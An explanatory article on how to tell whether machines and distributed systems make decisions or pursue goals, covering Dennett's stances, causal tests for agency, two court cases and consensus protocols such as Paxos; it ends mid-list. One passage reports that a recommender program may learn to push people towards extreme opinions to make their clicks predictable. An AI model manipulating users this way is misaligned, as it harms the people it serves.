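# Detecting decisions and agendas in machines and distributed systems

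## What is meant by a decision, a goal and an agenda?

Companies, markets, insect colonies and computer programs all do one thing when they could have done another, and many of them keep acting in ways that push in the same direction. People describe this in human terms, saying that the market has decided, the company is after its rival's customers, or the program wants to win. Detecting decisions and agendas means finding out when such descriptions are correct. This includes working out whether and when a system settled on a course of action in a single case, and whether a long run of events serves a goal or only seems to. It is hardest where no person or component is in charge, because there is nobody to ask and no obvious place to look.

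There are three separate questions to ask about a system: whether a given event was a decision, whether many decisions serve one goal, and whether the system has experiences, so that being that system feels like something. Establishing that a program made a decision, and that its decisions serve a goal, does not settle whether it has experiences. A lottery draw determines who gets the prize, but nobody aimed at that winner. A chess program may choose every move in order to win, but that does not show that it minds losing. In *Intentional Systems*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) noted that people successfully treated the chess computers of his day as having goals without taking any view on whether the machines were conscious. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) similarly defines an intentional agent as an entity that can act towards goals on the basis of states such as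 beliefs and desires, and does not include feeling in the definition.

### The basic terms

A *distributed system* has parts that act on local information, and no part holds the state of the whole. An ant colony is an example, since no ant has a map of all the colony's trails. In *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, Lamport (1978) described a distributed computing system as a collection of processes (running programs) that are separated in space and exchange messages. His example was the ARPA net, the forerunner of the internet. He counted a system as distributed if a message takes long enough to arrive that the sender may have done several other things in the meantime, which leaves each process with slightly outdated information about the others.

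A *decision* is an event that settles which of several open courses a system takes, as when a navigation program with two available routes picks the motorway. This definition is wide enough to include a lottery draw, and some writers want to reserve the word for something more demanding. Its advantage is that it does not require a decider. In an example from Lamport's paper, several processes share a resource, such as a printer, that only one can use at a time. A process that wants the printer sends a time-stamped request to all the others, and each process keeps its own queue of requests, which no other process sees. A process takes the printer once its request is first in its own queue and it has received a message with a later time stamp from every other process. The processes thus settle whose turn it is, in an order they all agree on, without a central scheduler or central store.

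A *goal* is an outcome that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about. A driverless taxi's steering, for example, is organised to bring it to the passenger's address, so if a van blocks the street, the taxi finds another street. A dropped cup's fall is not organised to reach the floor, since the cup will land on a table if one is in the way. Parking the van in the street to see what the taxi does would be an *intervention*, which is a deliberate change to one part of a system or its surroundings, made to see what else changes.

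An *agenda* is a goal that a system pursues across many decisions over time, whether or not anyone has stated it. For example, a supermarket chain has an agenda if it buys building plots near its shops for ten years to keep competitors off them, even if that goal isn't written in any company document.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, describe a system either as a device, by its responses to inputs, or as an agent, by what it is trying to achieve. A vending machine is a device because a list of its buttons and products describes it fully. A strong chess program is an agent because an opponent learns more from knowing that it plays to win than from any list of responses they could remember. Orseau and colleagues stress that the distinction depends on what the observer already knows and how well they can use each kind of description. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye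 of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively, because such a measure only indicates how well a formal model fits a system.

Software engineers also use "agent" in a narrower sense, for programs that carry out tasks with some independence. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) ties the term to persistent, goal-directed computation that generates its courses of action as it goes. This computation has limited resources and operates in an environment that includes people and that nobody has fully specified. A program sold as an AI agent is an agent in Orseau and colleagues' sense only if its goal is the best guide to what it does.

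Two further terms come from the mathematics of decision-making. At each step, a system receives an observation *x* and returns an action *y*. A *policy*, usually written π, is the rule by which the system selects its next action, given everything it has observed and done so far. The rule may be random, in which case it gives a probability for each action. For example, a program might play rock, paper and scissors with a probability of one third each. A *utility function*, *u*, gives each outcome a numerical score, which a goal-directed system is modelled as trying to raise. In chess, the score might be 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss.

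The two fit together as follows. In the version that Orseau and colleagues use, *u* gives every history of observations and actions a score between 0 and 1, and the value *V* of taking an action now is

V = E[ *u* + γ*V*′ ]

where E stands for the average over what the environment may do next, *V*′ is the value of whatever the policy goes on to do, and γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that makes later scores count for less. A perfectly rational agent always takes an action of the highest value. A more realistic one does so with probability 1 − ε and otherwise does something else, where ε is its rate of error.

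Every agent and every device therefore has a policy, but the two differ in how one writes the policy down. Orseau and colleagues built a small grid world in which a triangle moves among walls and four coloured balloons. To describe the triangle as a device, one fills in a table that gives its next move for each combination of the kind of cell it faces and the direction it last moved. The table has 24 entries, so there are on the order of 10¹⁴ possible tables. To describe the triangle as an agent, one names one of the four balloons as its goal, and the moves follow from the layout of the grid.

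### Three stances towards a system

Dennett introduced the idea that one thing can be described in several ways, and that some descriptions predict better than others. He distinguished three strategies, which he called stances.

To take the *physical stance* is to predict what a thing will do from its material make-up and the laws of nature. This stance is enough for a falling stone, because Newton's mechanics gives its whole path. Orseau and colleagues point out that if we said the stone wants to reach the ground, we would still have to explain why it wants to get there along a parabola rather than some other curve, and the quickest way to do that is to use Newton's mechanics.

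Someone who takes the *design stance* ignores what a thing is made of and assumes that it will work as designed. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) gives the example of an alarm clock, where almost anyone can tell from the dial when it will ring without knowing whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips. The prediction holds only as long as the clock works. If it were pumped full of liquid helium, one would again have to rely on physics alone to predict what it would do.

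The *intentional stance* treats a system as a rational agent. ("Intentional" here refers to the way beliefs and desires are about something, and only indirectly to doing things on purpose.) One works out what the system ought to believe, given its position in the world and its purpose, then what it ought to want, and then predicts that it will do whatever would best satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true.

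A chess computer shows why it can be useful to treat a machine as having a goal. In principle, one could predict its reply to a move from the physical stance, by tracing electrical energy through the machine, or from the design stance, by following the program instruction by instruction. Dennett thought both methods hopeless in practice for the best machines of 1971, which had become too complex for even their designers to follow. A human opponent does better to work out the best move, given the rules and the goal of checkmate, and expect the computer to make it. This often leaves more than one candidate, but it still narrows the prediction, because most positions allow many legal moves and only a few are good.

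The design stance simplifies prediction by assuming that nothing has broken. The intentional stance also assumes that the design is good, so a player who relies on it will be surprised if a programming mistake makes the computer give away its queen. Dennett observed that the same person can treat the computer as a rational opponent while playing it, as a design while improving its program, and as a physical object while repairing it. He later went further, claiming that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts really does have beliefs, and philosophers have debated this ever since.

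### Why the thermostat is the borderline case

A household thermostat can be described from all three stances. From the physical stance, it may be a strip of two bonded metals that bends as it warms and breaks an electrical contact. From the design stance, it is a device that switches the heating on when the room is colder than the setting. From the intentional stance, it wants the room at 19 degrees and believes that the room is at 17, so it turns the heating on.

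The stone clearly belongs with the devices. Orseau and colleagues place the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, at the other end. This network plays at a high level even without searching through future moves, so in one sense it merely reacts. But a mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, while a few words are enough to describe it as trying to win at Go. For the thermostat, the reactive description (if the room is too cold, start heating) and the goal-based one (keep the room close to the setting) are about equally simple, which Orseau and colleagues say puts it "on the knife edge".

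In the idealised form of their method, two descriptions are equally simple if they take the same number of bits to write down. A description of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each additional bit halves its initial credibility. Two descriptions of the same length therefore start with equal weights, and if they predict the same behaviour, their weights stay equal however long one watches. In ordinary use, the thermostat's two descriptions predict the same switching, so observing the living room for longer would not help to decide between them.

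We can learn a little more by intervening on a system. Dennett remarks that one could connect a thermostat's control mechanism to other sensors and switches and have it regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. The mechanism itself would not have to change, so it seems too generous to credit it with a belief about heat. He then imagines a thermostat that also sees people shivering, listens to complaints about the cold, knows that Winnipeg is cold in December, and orders its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, it could do fewer other jobs without being reorganised internally, and it becomes more natural to say that it is concerned with the warmth of this particular room. On this view, no sharp line separates the thermostat from systems with full-blown goals.

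The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a firmer test. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he considers an animal that looks for food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. No single chemical or mechanical explanation covers just those behaviours, but in each case the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. Bennett thinks it is worth explaining behaviour by goals when a goal unites behaviours that no single mechanism does. A simple thermostat would fail this test, because one mechanism explains every time it closes the switch.

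Most recent writers also exclude the thermostat, but for different reasons. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) says it lacks the internal dynamics to evaluate alternatives and "merely reacts". *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) says it has a minimal mandate, the set temperature, but is not an agent because it only compares two numbers and does not weigh what the difference means in its situation. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) acknowledges that some work in artificial intelligence counts thermostats as agents, but sets that usage aside because its subject is the kind of agency that underlies human decision-making. These writers disagree with Dennett about how much a system must do before the word "agent" is useful, not about how a thermostat works. A claim that a system is or is not an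 agent therefore means little unless one knows which standard the speaker is using.

### Two ways to be wrong

Anyone who looks for purposes can see one that is not there. Suppose that five petrol stations along one road raise their prices on the same morning because the wholesaler they all buy from raised its price overnight. A driver could conclude that the owners made a deal, but each owner has only passed on a cost, and they had no joint aim. The mistake is easy to make because a deal would also explain the price rises. Dennett caricatures this kind of explanation by supposing that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This theory correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but everyone already knew that, and the beliefs and desires were chosen to fit it.

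The opposite mistake is to miss a purpose that is there. A hospital purchasing officer who wants one supplier to get the contracts might find a fault in every rival bid, such as a late form, a missing certificate or a doubtful reference. Each refusal would satisfy an auditor who read only that file, so the agenda shows only across the whole run of refusals. In a year when no contracts come up, it may not show at all. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* gives this as a general reason not to judge agency by behaviour alone, since outside circumstances can prevent a system from doing what it otherwise could.

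An observer can know a system in great detail and still miss its purpose. Dennett imagines Martians who know enough physics to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. They could still overlook that countless other movements, by this broker or someone else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. They would then have missed a real pattern, the one that matters to anyone asking what the broker was doing.

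Avoiding one mistake tends to make the other more likely. An investigator who requires very strong evidence before attributing a purpose will accuse fewer innocent petrol stations but miss more guilty purchasing officers.

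## What counts as a decision in a machine?

The broad definition of a decision covers even a lottery draw, but someone who asks whether a bank's computer decided to refuse a loan usually means more. They may want to know whether the program compared the options, or whether it would have acted differently if a refusal had different effects. A machine can meet one of these standards without meeting the other.

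### Four criteria

The weakest criterion is *branching*. A program branches when what it does depends on a condition, as when a ticket barrier opens for a valid ticket and stays shut for an invalid one. By this standard, a thermostat decides something each time it switches the heating on, but a program that prints the same greeting whatever anyone types decides nothing. A programmer can find the branches by reading the code, but there are far too many for the criterion to be much use alone.

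A stricter criterion is *evaluation*, where the system scores its options and takes the one with the best score. A navigation program does this when it estimates the driving time for each route and picks the fastest. The ticket barrier does not, because it never compares opening with staying shut. A system still evaluates if its scores are wrong, as when a navigation program with a ten-year-old map estimates the time for a route over a bridge that has since closed.

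That program would fail the criterion of *sensitivity to consequences*, which requires that a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, base their definition of an agent on this idea. One of their examples is a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. If the firm learned that its customers had begun to care more about price, it would probably charge a different price. They contrast the firm with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe but would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

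The most demanding criterion is *commitment*, which comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. He studied intentions to do something later, rather than the intention with which someone acts in the moment. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (Bridewell, 2022) identifies three features of such intentions in Bratman's account. They store the result of deliberation, so someone who decided this morning to walk to the bakery need not reconsider it at noon. They are fairly stable, which lets other people rely on them. They also constrain later choices. The walker can easily stop at the shop next door, but can buy only as much as they can carry, and can already plan on a sandwich for tomorrow.

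A chess program that works out every move from scratch makes no commitments in this sense. Its moves may fit together, but only because the same calculation favours each of them. A delivery robot that books a lift for three o'clock and arranges its other errands around the booking comes closer to making a commitment. Since the 1980s, engineers have built "belief-desire-intention" systems, which store explicit intentions and act on them. Bridewell warns that "intention" means much less in these systems than in everyday life. If we know a person's plan, we can predict which objects and events will matter to them, but we may not be able to do the same for such a program.

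The four criteria are ordered roughly from weak to strong, but a system can meet a stronger one without meeting every weaker one. For example, an animal that learns by trial and error may adapt to consequences without comparing its options.

### How to test for sensitivity to consequences

Kenton and colleagues turn this criterion into an experimental procedure. Their simplest example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares in a row and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so with probability *p* = 0.75 the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

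The experimenter first lists the *object-level variables*, which describe what happens in a single trial. Here they are the mouse's choice *D*, its final position *X*, and *U*, which is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. Each has a *mechanism variable*, which specifies how it depends on the others. The mechanism for *X* is the slipperiness of the ice, given by *p*, the mechanism for *U* is the chance *q* that the cheese is on the right, and the mechanism for *D* is the mouse's decision rule.

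The experimenter can intervene on either kind of variable. Pushing the mouse to the left in one trial changes only an object-level variable. Moving the cheese in every trial changes a mechanism, and it gives the mouse a chance to learn about the change and adapt its rule. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7

and if it goes left, its chance is 0.3. The difference between the two is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1), so going right is better when *p* and *q* are both above one half or both below it. If the experimenter lowers *q* to 0.1, a mouse that wants cheese should learn to go left. If they instead lower *p* to 0.25, it should also learn to go left, because it will then usually slide to the right.

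To find out which variables depend on which, the experimenter takes two at a time, holds all the others fixed, varies one and checks whether the other changes. If it does, they draw an arrow from the variable they varied to the one that changed. For the mouse, this gives arrows from the ice and the cheese's location to the decision rule.

The next step is to separate what the mouse is after from what is only a means to it. The experimenter makes two checks on each arrow between mechanisms:

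- They cut the variable at the start of the arrow off from everything it affects. If the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. Getting the cheese affects nothing further in the model, so there is nothing to cut, and the mouse still adapts to where the cheese is.
- They cut the variable at the end of the arrow off from everything it affects. If the mouse's choice no longer influences its position, it has no reason to adapt to the cheese. If its rule kept changing anyway, something other than the consequences of its choice would be driving the change.

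Kenton and colleagues call an arrow *terminal* if the response remains in the first check and disappears in the second. Their algorithm labels a variable a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and a utility, meaning something the agent values for its own sake, if a terminal arrow leads out of its mechanism. It labels all other variables chance. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. The algorithm therefore labels the mouse's choice a decision, the cheese a utility and the mouse's position chance.

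Kenton and colleagues prove that the labels are correct under assumptions including that agents always choose the best available rule, break ties in a fixed way and can adapt to every intervention. Real systems rarely do all this, so a negative result may mean only that the machine did not detect the change or could not determine how to respond.

The procedure has two advantages over Orseau and colleagues' method, which compares description lengths. It works for a system with a single yes-or-no choice, whose behaviour can be described so briefly that citing a goal could not shorten the description. It also excludes the rock in the pipe, which a method based only on actual behaviour could misclassify as an agent.

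### A thermostat and a controller that learns

Suppose *D* is the position of a heater's switch, *X* is the room's temperature an hour later, and *U* is 1 if that temperature is close to 19 degrees and 0 otherwise. An ordinary thermostat follows the fixed rule of switching the heater on when the room is below 19 degrees.

Suppose someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. On a cold evening the thermostat switches it on, the room gets colder, and the thermostat leaves it on. Its rule has not changed. The rule also stays the same if the people in the room come to prefer 16 degrees but nobody touches the dial. No arrow leads into the rule from any other mechanism, so the algorithm labels the switch position as chance and finds no decision or utility.

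Suppose instead that the heater's controller retrains itself every week by trying different rules and keeping the one with the highest score. With a normal heater, it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold. If someone reverses the heater's effect, the controller scores badly for a while, then learns to turn the heater on when the room is too warm. So there is an arrow from the heater's effect to the rule. That arrow is not terminal, because if the score no longer depended on the temperature, retraining would no longer adapt the rule to the heater's effect.

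If the experimenter changes the score to reward 16 degrees, the rule changes too. If the experimenter disconnects the switch from the heater, every rule scores the same, so changing the score no longer changes the rule. The arrow from the score to the rule is therefore terminal, and the algorithm labels the switch position a decision and the score a utility.

On an ordinary evening, the two devices could have the same rule in memory and behave identically. They differ in whether the rule would change, which depends on what one counts as part of the system. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the thermostat's designers had known about the altered heater, they would probably have designed a different thermostat. The thermostat together with its design process therefore passes the test. Similarly, for most systems that engineers train by reward, the training process passes but the finished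 policy usually does not, because it no longer changes.

By this test, a chess program that has stopped learning makes no decisions, which seems odd when it can still beat a grandmaster. Kenton and colleagues accept that including the creation process may be inconvenient, but they regard it as an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them. This is a good answer if we want to know why a rule is the way it is. A thermostat's designers, for example, chose its rule for its consequences, perhaps years before the thermostat was used. But the test does not measure how well a finished device pursues a goal, so it is little reassurance that a powerful program fails the test once it has stopped learning.

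The choice of variables raises a more serious problem. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes something a mechanism. One can write the same causal model of the mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them. The paper proposes a measure of goal-directedness that does not need mechanism variables. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the labels depend on which variables the investigator includes. If the model of the learning controller left out the switch, the algorithm would label the room's temperature the decision, and if it left out the score, the algorithm would label the temperature a utility.

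Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) show in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* why some requirement of change is still needed. If a system's utility function gives every outcome the same score, whatever the system does is optimal, and even a fixed thermostat counts as a rational agent. This description fits any behaviour, so it predicts nothing. The three researchers therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

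The test can also reveal influences that a system's designers overlooked. A program that recommends articles or videos may learn to push people towards extreme opinions, because their clicks then become easier to predict. Earlier researchers proposed to prevent this by rewarding the program for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of real clicks. But Kenton and colleagues point out that designers usually build such models from past users' behaviour. If people reacted differently to the recommendations, the model would change, and so would the program's policy. The policy would therefore still depend on how its recommendations change people's opinions, which the designers wanted to avoid.

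### Token, answer or plan?

A language model, the type of program behind chatbots, writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. One could look for a decision in the choice of a token, in the finished answer, or in a plan that guides many answers.

Choosing a token clearly involves branching. It also involves evaluation in a thin sense, since the probabilities rank the candidates, but a high probability does not necessarily mean that the model has compared the results of choosing each one. Most of these choices matter little. For example, a letter refusing a loan might begin with "Unfortunately" or "We regret".

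For the applicant, the whole answer is therefore a better unit of decision than a single token. Suppose a bank gives a language model the same application 100 times. If the model refuses it 97 times in different words, the application and the model's training largely determined the answer before the software picked the first token. If the model refuses it 50 times, chance played a large part, and a single token may have determined the result.

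Sensitivity to consequences is harder to assess. A language model's internal settings normally stay fixed while people use it, so one would expect the finished model to fail Kenton and colleagues' standard and its training process to pass. But suppose the bank's software treats "1" as approval and "0" as refusal, and someone tells the model that the two codes have been swapped. If the model then swaps its outputs, its behaviour has adapted to a change in their effects without retraining. This is weak evidence if the message amounts to an instruction to swap the codes, but stronger if the model has to work out from a passing remark in a long document that its outputs now have the opposite effect.

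Commitment applies mainly to plans. Suppose an AI agent has to move a shop's website to a new server and begins by writing a list of steps. The list is a commitment only if it guides what the agent does afterwards, so that the agent rules out conflicting actions and does not reopen every choice along the way. One way to check is to change the list halfway through. If the agent carries on as before, something else was guiding it, and finding out what may require evidence from inside the model. Individual tokens also affect what comes later, because they remain in the text, but they don't necessarily commit the model, which can write "yes" and take it back in the next sentence.

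Which of these units to use depends on the purpose. Someone appealing a refused loan needs to look at the answer, while someone who wants to stop a long project before it does damage needs to look at the plan.

### Could a deterministic machine have done otherwise?

A deterministic program always produces the same output from the same input and starting state. One could object that such a program never decides anything, because it could not have done anything else.

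The objection depends on what "could have done otherwise" means. It might mean that the machine, in the same state and with the same input, could have produced a different output, which is impossible for a deterministic machine. It might also mean that the machine would have done something else if its input, or the effects of its actions, had been different. A ticket barrier that opened for a valid ticket would have stayed shut for an invalid one. In this sense, a course of action is open to a machine if the machine would take it in some circumstances.

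Kenton and colleagues' test relies on the second meaning. In their models, a decision rule is a deterministic function of what the agent observes and of a separate source of randomness, which the rule can ignore. A mouse that always goes right can still pass, as long as it would learn to go left if the cheese moved.

Adding randomness would do little to help a machine decide. A thermostat that tossed a coin before switching on could do different things from the same starting state, but it would not be any better at deciding. If determinism ruled out decisions in machines, and human brains turned out to be deterministic, then people would not make decisions either. Some philosophers think people would then not be morally responsible for what they do, but even they can distinguish someone who chose to leave a party from someone whose friends carried them out.

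### How two courts answered

Courts sometimes have to rule on whether a decision took place, because people's rights depend on it. In November 2014, the Australian taxpayer Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest charges. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. A tax officer spoke to both men and then keyed some details into a template for bulk letters. The computer system generated a letter, which went out before the officer had read it. In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" an estimated interest charge. Pintarich borrowed money and paid on time, but the tax office later claimed it had issued the letter in error and refused to cancel most of the interest.

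In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges thought that the tax office's letter to Pintarich most naturally meant that his payment would clear the whole debt. But two of them ruled that nobody had decided to cancel the interest. In their view, such a decision required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expressed it. The officer had concluded that Pintarich could have until the end of January to pay, but had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much of it.

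Bridewell describes a distinction by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe that fits the majority's reasoning. An action can be intentional under one description and not under another, as when someone reaches for a book and knocks over a cup of coffee. The officer meant to confirm a payment date but not to cancel any interest.

The third judge, Duncan Kerr, disagreed. He thought that expecting a human mental process behind every decision might be becoming "an artefact of the past", since government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct was within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Otherwise, he argued, officials could disown a letter by saying that they had been thinking something else. He also noted that Pintarich's bank had relied on the letter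 when it lent him money. Commitments matter in Bratman's account partly because people rely on each other's announced intentions in this way.

The ruling leaves open the possibility that an automated system can make a decision. The majority accepted that their general description of decisions might not apply to every issue, and they thought the circumstances were unusual. The computer also only filled in a template. It never compared cancelling the interest with keeping it, so the case would not meet even the criterion of evaluation.

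The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered automated credit scoring by SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA how it had assessed her, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. SCHUFA argued that it only provided information and that its customers made the decisions.

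EU data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, but even then people are entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU considered whether producing a credit score could itself be such a decision.

The Court ruled that a credit score could count as a decision. In Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), Nathan Genicot identifies two arguments behind the ruling. First, according to the German court that had referred the case, a bank that received a poor score refused the loan "in almost all cases". Second, there would have been a gap in the law if the bank's refusal had been the only decision. SCHUFA would not have had to explain its score, and the bank could not have explained a score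 it had not calculated. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* adds that the CJEU left the German court to establish whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's case.

Under the CJEU's ruling, whether a credit score counts as a decision depends on how far it settles the outcome, not on whether anyone at SCHUFA thought about OQ. A score settles the outcome if a bank refuses everyone below a certain number, but it may not if a loan officer weighs it against the applicant's salary and savings. Genicot points out that this dependence on the lender makes the ruling hard to apply, because a credit agency has to inform people before it knows how lenders will use their scores. He suggests that the law could treat every credit score as a decision, and mentions the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores to consumers however lenders use them.

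## When is a decision taken if no single part takes it?

In the SCHUFA case, two organisations were involved in refusing a loan, and the CJEU could ask which of them had settled the outcome. A distributed system may have thousands of parts, none of which settles anything alone. Computer scientists have the most exact account of when such a system decides, because they can define every possible state of a network of machines and work out what could follow from each.

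### When only one outcome is left

Suppose several machines hold copies of a bank's records and must agree whether to enter a transfer or discard it. If one enters it and another discards it, the copies no longer match. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson studied a simple version of this problem in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985). Each machine starts with a value of 0 or 1 and exchanges messages with the others. At some point it may output a 0 or a 1, which it cannot change afterwards. All machines that output a value must output the same one.

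A *configuration* is a complete description of the system at one moment, including the internal state of every machine and every message sent but not yet received. The messages matter because two systems whose machines are in identical states can have different futures if different messages are on their way. A configuration is *bivalent* if both outcomes are still reachable from it, and *univalent* if only one is.

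The machines follow fixed rules, so only the timing and order of messages can leave both outcomes possible. Fischer and colleagues assume that messages can take any length of time and arrive out of order. An outcome is reachable if some order of delivery would lead to it. A deterministic machine could have done otherwise in a similar sense.

If a run starts in a bivalent configuration and ends with an output, a single step must have moved the system from a bivalent configuration to a univalent one. That step is the system's *commitment point*, after which only one outcome is reachable.

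In each step of this model, one machine checks for a message, updates its state and may send messages. One machine therefore always takes the decisive step, but it does not control the decision. The same step would have settled nothing if the other machines had been in different states, and the machine has no access to those states. Similarly, the ballot that gives a candidate a majority looks like any other ballot for that candidate.

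The commitment point can come well before any output. *Impossibility of Asynchronous Agreement* points out that a configuration cannot be bivalent once any process has decided, meaning that it has written its output. But a configuration can be univalent while every output is still blank. Suppose three machines never fail, and each sends its starting value to the other two, waits for theirs and outputs the majority value. If the starting values are 1, 1 and 0, the output will be 1 in whatever order the messages arrive. The messages only spread a result that the starting values had already settled, though an observer might take the exchange for deliberation.

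### Why agreement may never come

Fischer and colleagues proved that no set of rules can guarantee agreement if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one machine may stop without warning. Their proof assumes that some set of rules does guarantee agreement, and derives a contradiction in two stages.

The first stage shows that the system can start undecided. If the starting values always determined the outcome, some sets of values would lead to 0 and others to 1. Changing one machine's value at a time would eventually turn a set of one kind into a set of the other, so at some point changing a single machine's value would change the outcome. But that machine might stop before it sends anything. The others would then have to agree without it and would reach the same result whichever value it had, so the starting values cannot always determine the outcome.

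The second stage shows that unlucky timing can keep the system undecided. Suppose a message is waiting for machine P, and delivering it would settle the outcome no matter how long it was delayed. Then there must be two situations, one step apart, where delivering the message leads to 0 in one and to 1 in the other. If a different machine took the step between them, it could equally take that step after the delivery, when the outcome was already settled, so the step could not change the result. P must therefore have taken it. But P might now fall silent, and the others would have to agree without knowing whether P had taken the step. They would reach the same result either way, which contradicts the assumption that the step changed the outcome. So there is always an order of events that eventually delivers every message and still leaves both outcomes open.

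Agreement is difficult because no machine can tell whether another has stopped or is only slow. Fischer and colleagues did not conclude that agreement is impossible in practice, and suggested making more realistic assumptions about timing or accepting rules that lead to agreement with probability 1 instead of with certainty. Still, their result shows that activity alone is not reliable evidence of a decision, since machines can exchange messages indefinitely without deciding anything.

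### The third of five machines

Paxos is a practical method of reaching agreement. *The Part-Time Parliament* (Lamport, 1998) introduced it as the procedure of a fictional parliament on the Greek island of Paxos, and *Paxos Made Simple* (Lamport, 2001) explained it without the fictional setting.

Suppose a bank keeps its records on five servers, A to E. An account holds £100, and its two owners, Anna and Ben, each try to withdraw £80 at almost the same time from different terminals. The servers have to agree which withdrawal comes next, because the account cannot cover both.

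Anna's terminal gives its proposal the number 1. It asks the servers to promise not to accept any lower-numbered proposal, and to report the highest-numbered proposal they have already accepted, if any. Servers A, B and C make the promise and have nothing to report. Three servers are a majority of the five, so the terminal may ask them to accept proposal 1, "Anna's withdrawal". Server A accepts, then B, then C. Under the rules of Paxos, the system has chosen Anna's withdrawal as soon as the third server accepts.

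At that moment, none of the machines has the information that this has happened. Server C has a record of its own acceptance but has received nothing from A or B. All three servers have sent notices of their acceptance, but none has arrived, and the terminal that made the proposal is still waiting.

The choice is nevertheless final. Suppose Ben's terminal now starts proposal 2. It needs replies from three servers, and at least one of them must be A, B or C, because only D and E are left. That server reports that it has accepted Anna's withdrawal. A terminal must adopt the value of the highest-numbered proposal reported to it, so proposal 2 will also be for Anna's withdrawal, and so will every later proposal.

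A moment earlier, the outcome was still open. Servers A and B had accepted, and the request to C was on its way. If Ben's request for a promise had reached C, D and E first, they would have had no earlier acceptances to report and would have promised to refuse proposal 1. Ben's terminal could then have proposed his own withdrawal, and those three servers could have accepted it. This was no longer possible once the request to accept proposal 1 reached C.

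We can't conclude that C made the decision. If B and C accepted without any message passing between them, and the machines share no clock, nothing inside the system determines which of them accepted third. Fischer and colleagues prove that two steps by different machines lead to the same configuration in either order if neither step depends on the other. So there may be no answer to which server made the difference between two acceptances and three, even though that difference is definite.

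Finding out what the system has chosen can also be difficult. Lamport notes that if messages go missing, a system can choose a value without any machine ever detecting it. Suppose that A and B have accepted Anna's withdrawal, D and E have not, and C has broken down. The system has chosen the withdrawal only if C accepted it before failing, and querying the other four servers will not show whether it did.

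Lamport's remedy is to make a new proposal. Any three of the four working servers include A or B, so the new proposal has to be for Anna's withdrawal. Once three servers accept it and report back, an investigator knows that the withdrawal has been chosen. But if C never accepted the earlier proposal, the new one completed the choice. An investigator may therefore be unable to find out whether such a system has decided without helping it to decide.

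Fischer and colleagues' theorem applies to Paxos too. Ben's terminal could collect promises for proposal 2 before the servers accept proposal 1, Anna's terminal could then collect promises for proposal 3, and so on forever, each blocking the other's proposals. The solution is to let only one machine make proposals. Electing that machine reliably requires randomness or real time, for example treating a machine as failed if it does not answer within a second. If the election goes wrong and two machines make proposals, they may delay the choice, but the system still cannot choose two different values.

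### How to photograph a moving system

To find out whether the servers have chosen, an investigator could try to record the state of the whole system. Chandy and Lamport (1985), in *Distributed Snapshots*, compare this to photographing a sky full of migrating birds that is too large for one photograph. The photographers have to take several pictures at slightly different moments, while the birds keep moving, and combine them into a meaningful picture of the whole scene.

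Carelessly combining records of a system's separate parts gives false results. In one of Chandy and Lamport's examples, two machines pass a single token back and forth. If someone records the first machine while it holds the token, then records the link just after the machine sends it, the combined record will show two tokens. If they record the link first and the machine afterwards, it may show none.

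Chandy and Lamport's method uses special messages called *markers*:

- A machine starts the snapshot by recording its own state. It then sends a marker along each outgoing link before it sends anything else.
- When another machine receives its first marker, it records its own state, records that link as empty and sends markers along its own outgoing links.
- For each of its other incoming links, it lists the messages that arrive after it recorded its state and before a marker arrives on that link. These messages were in transit.

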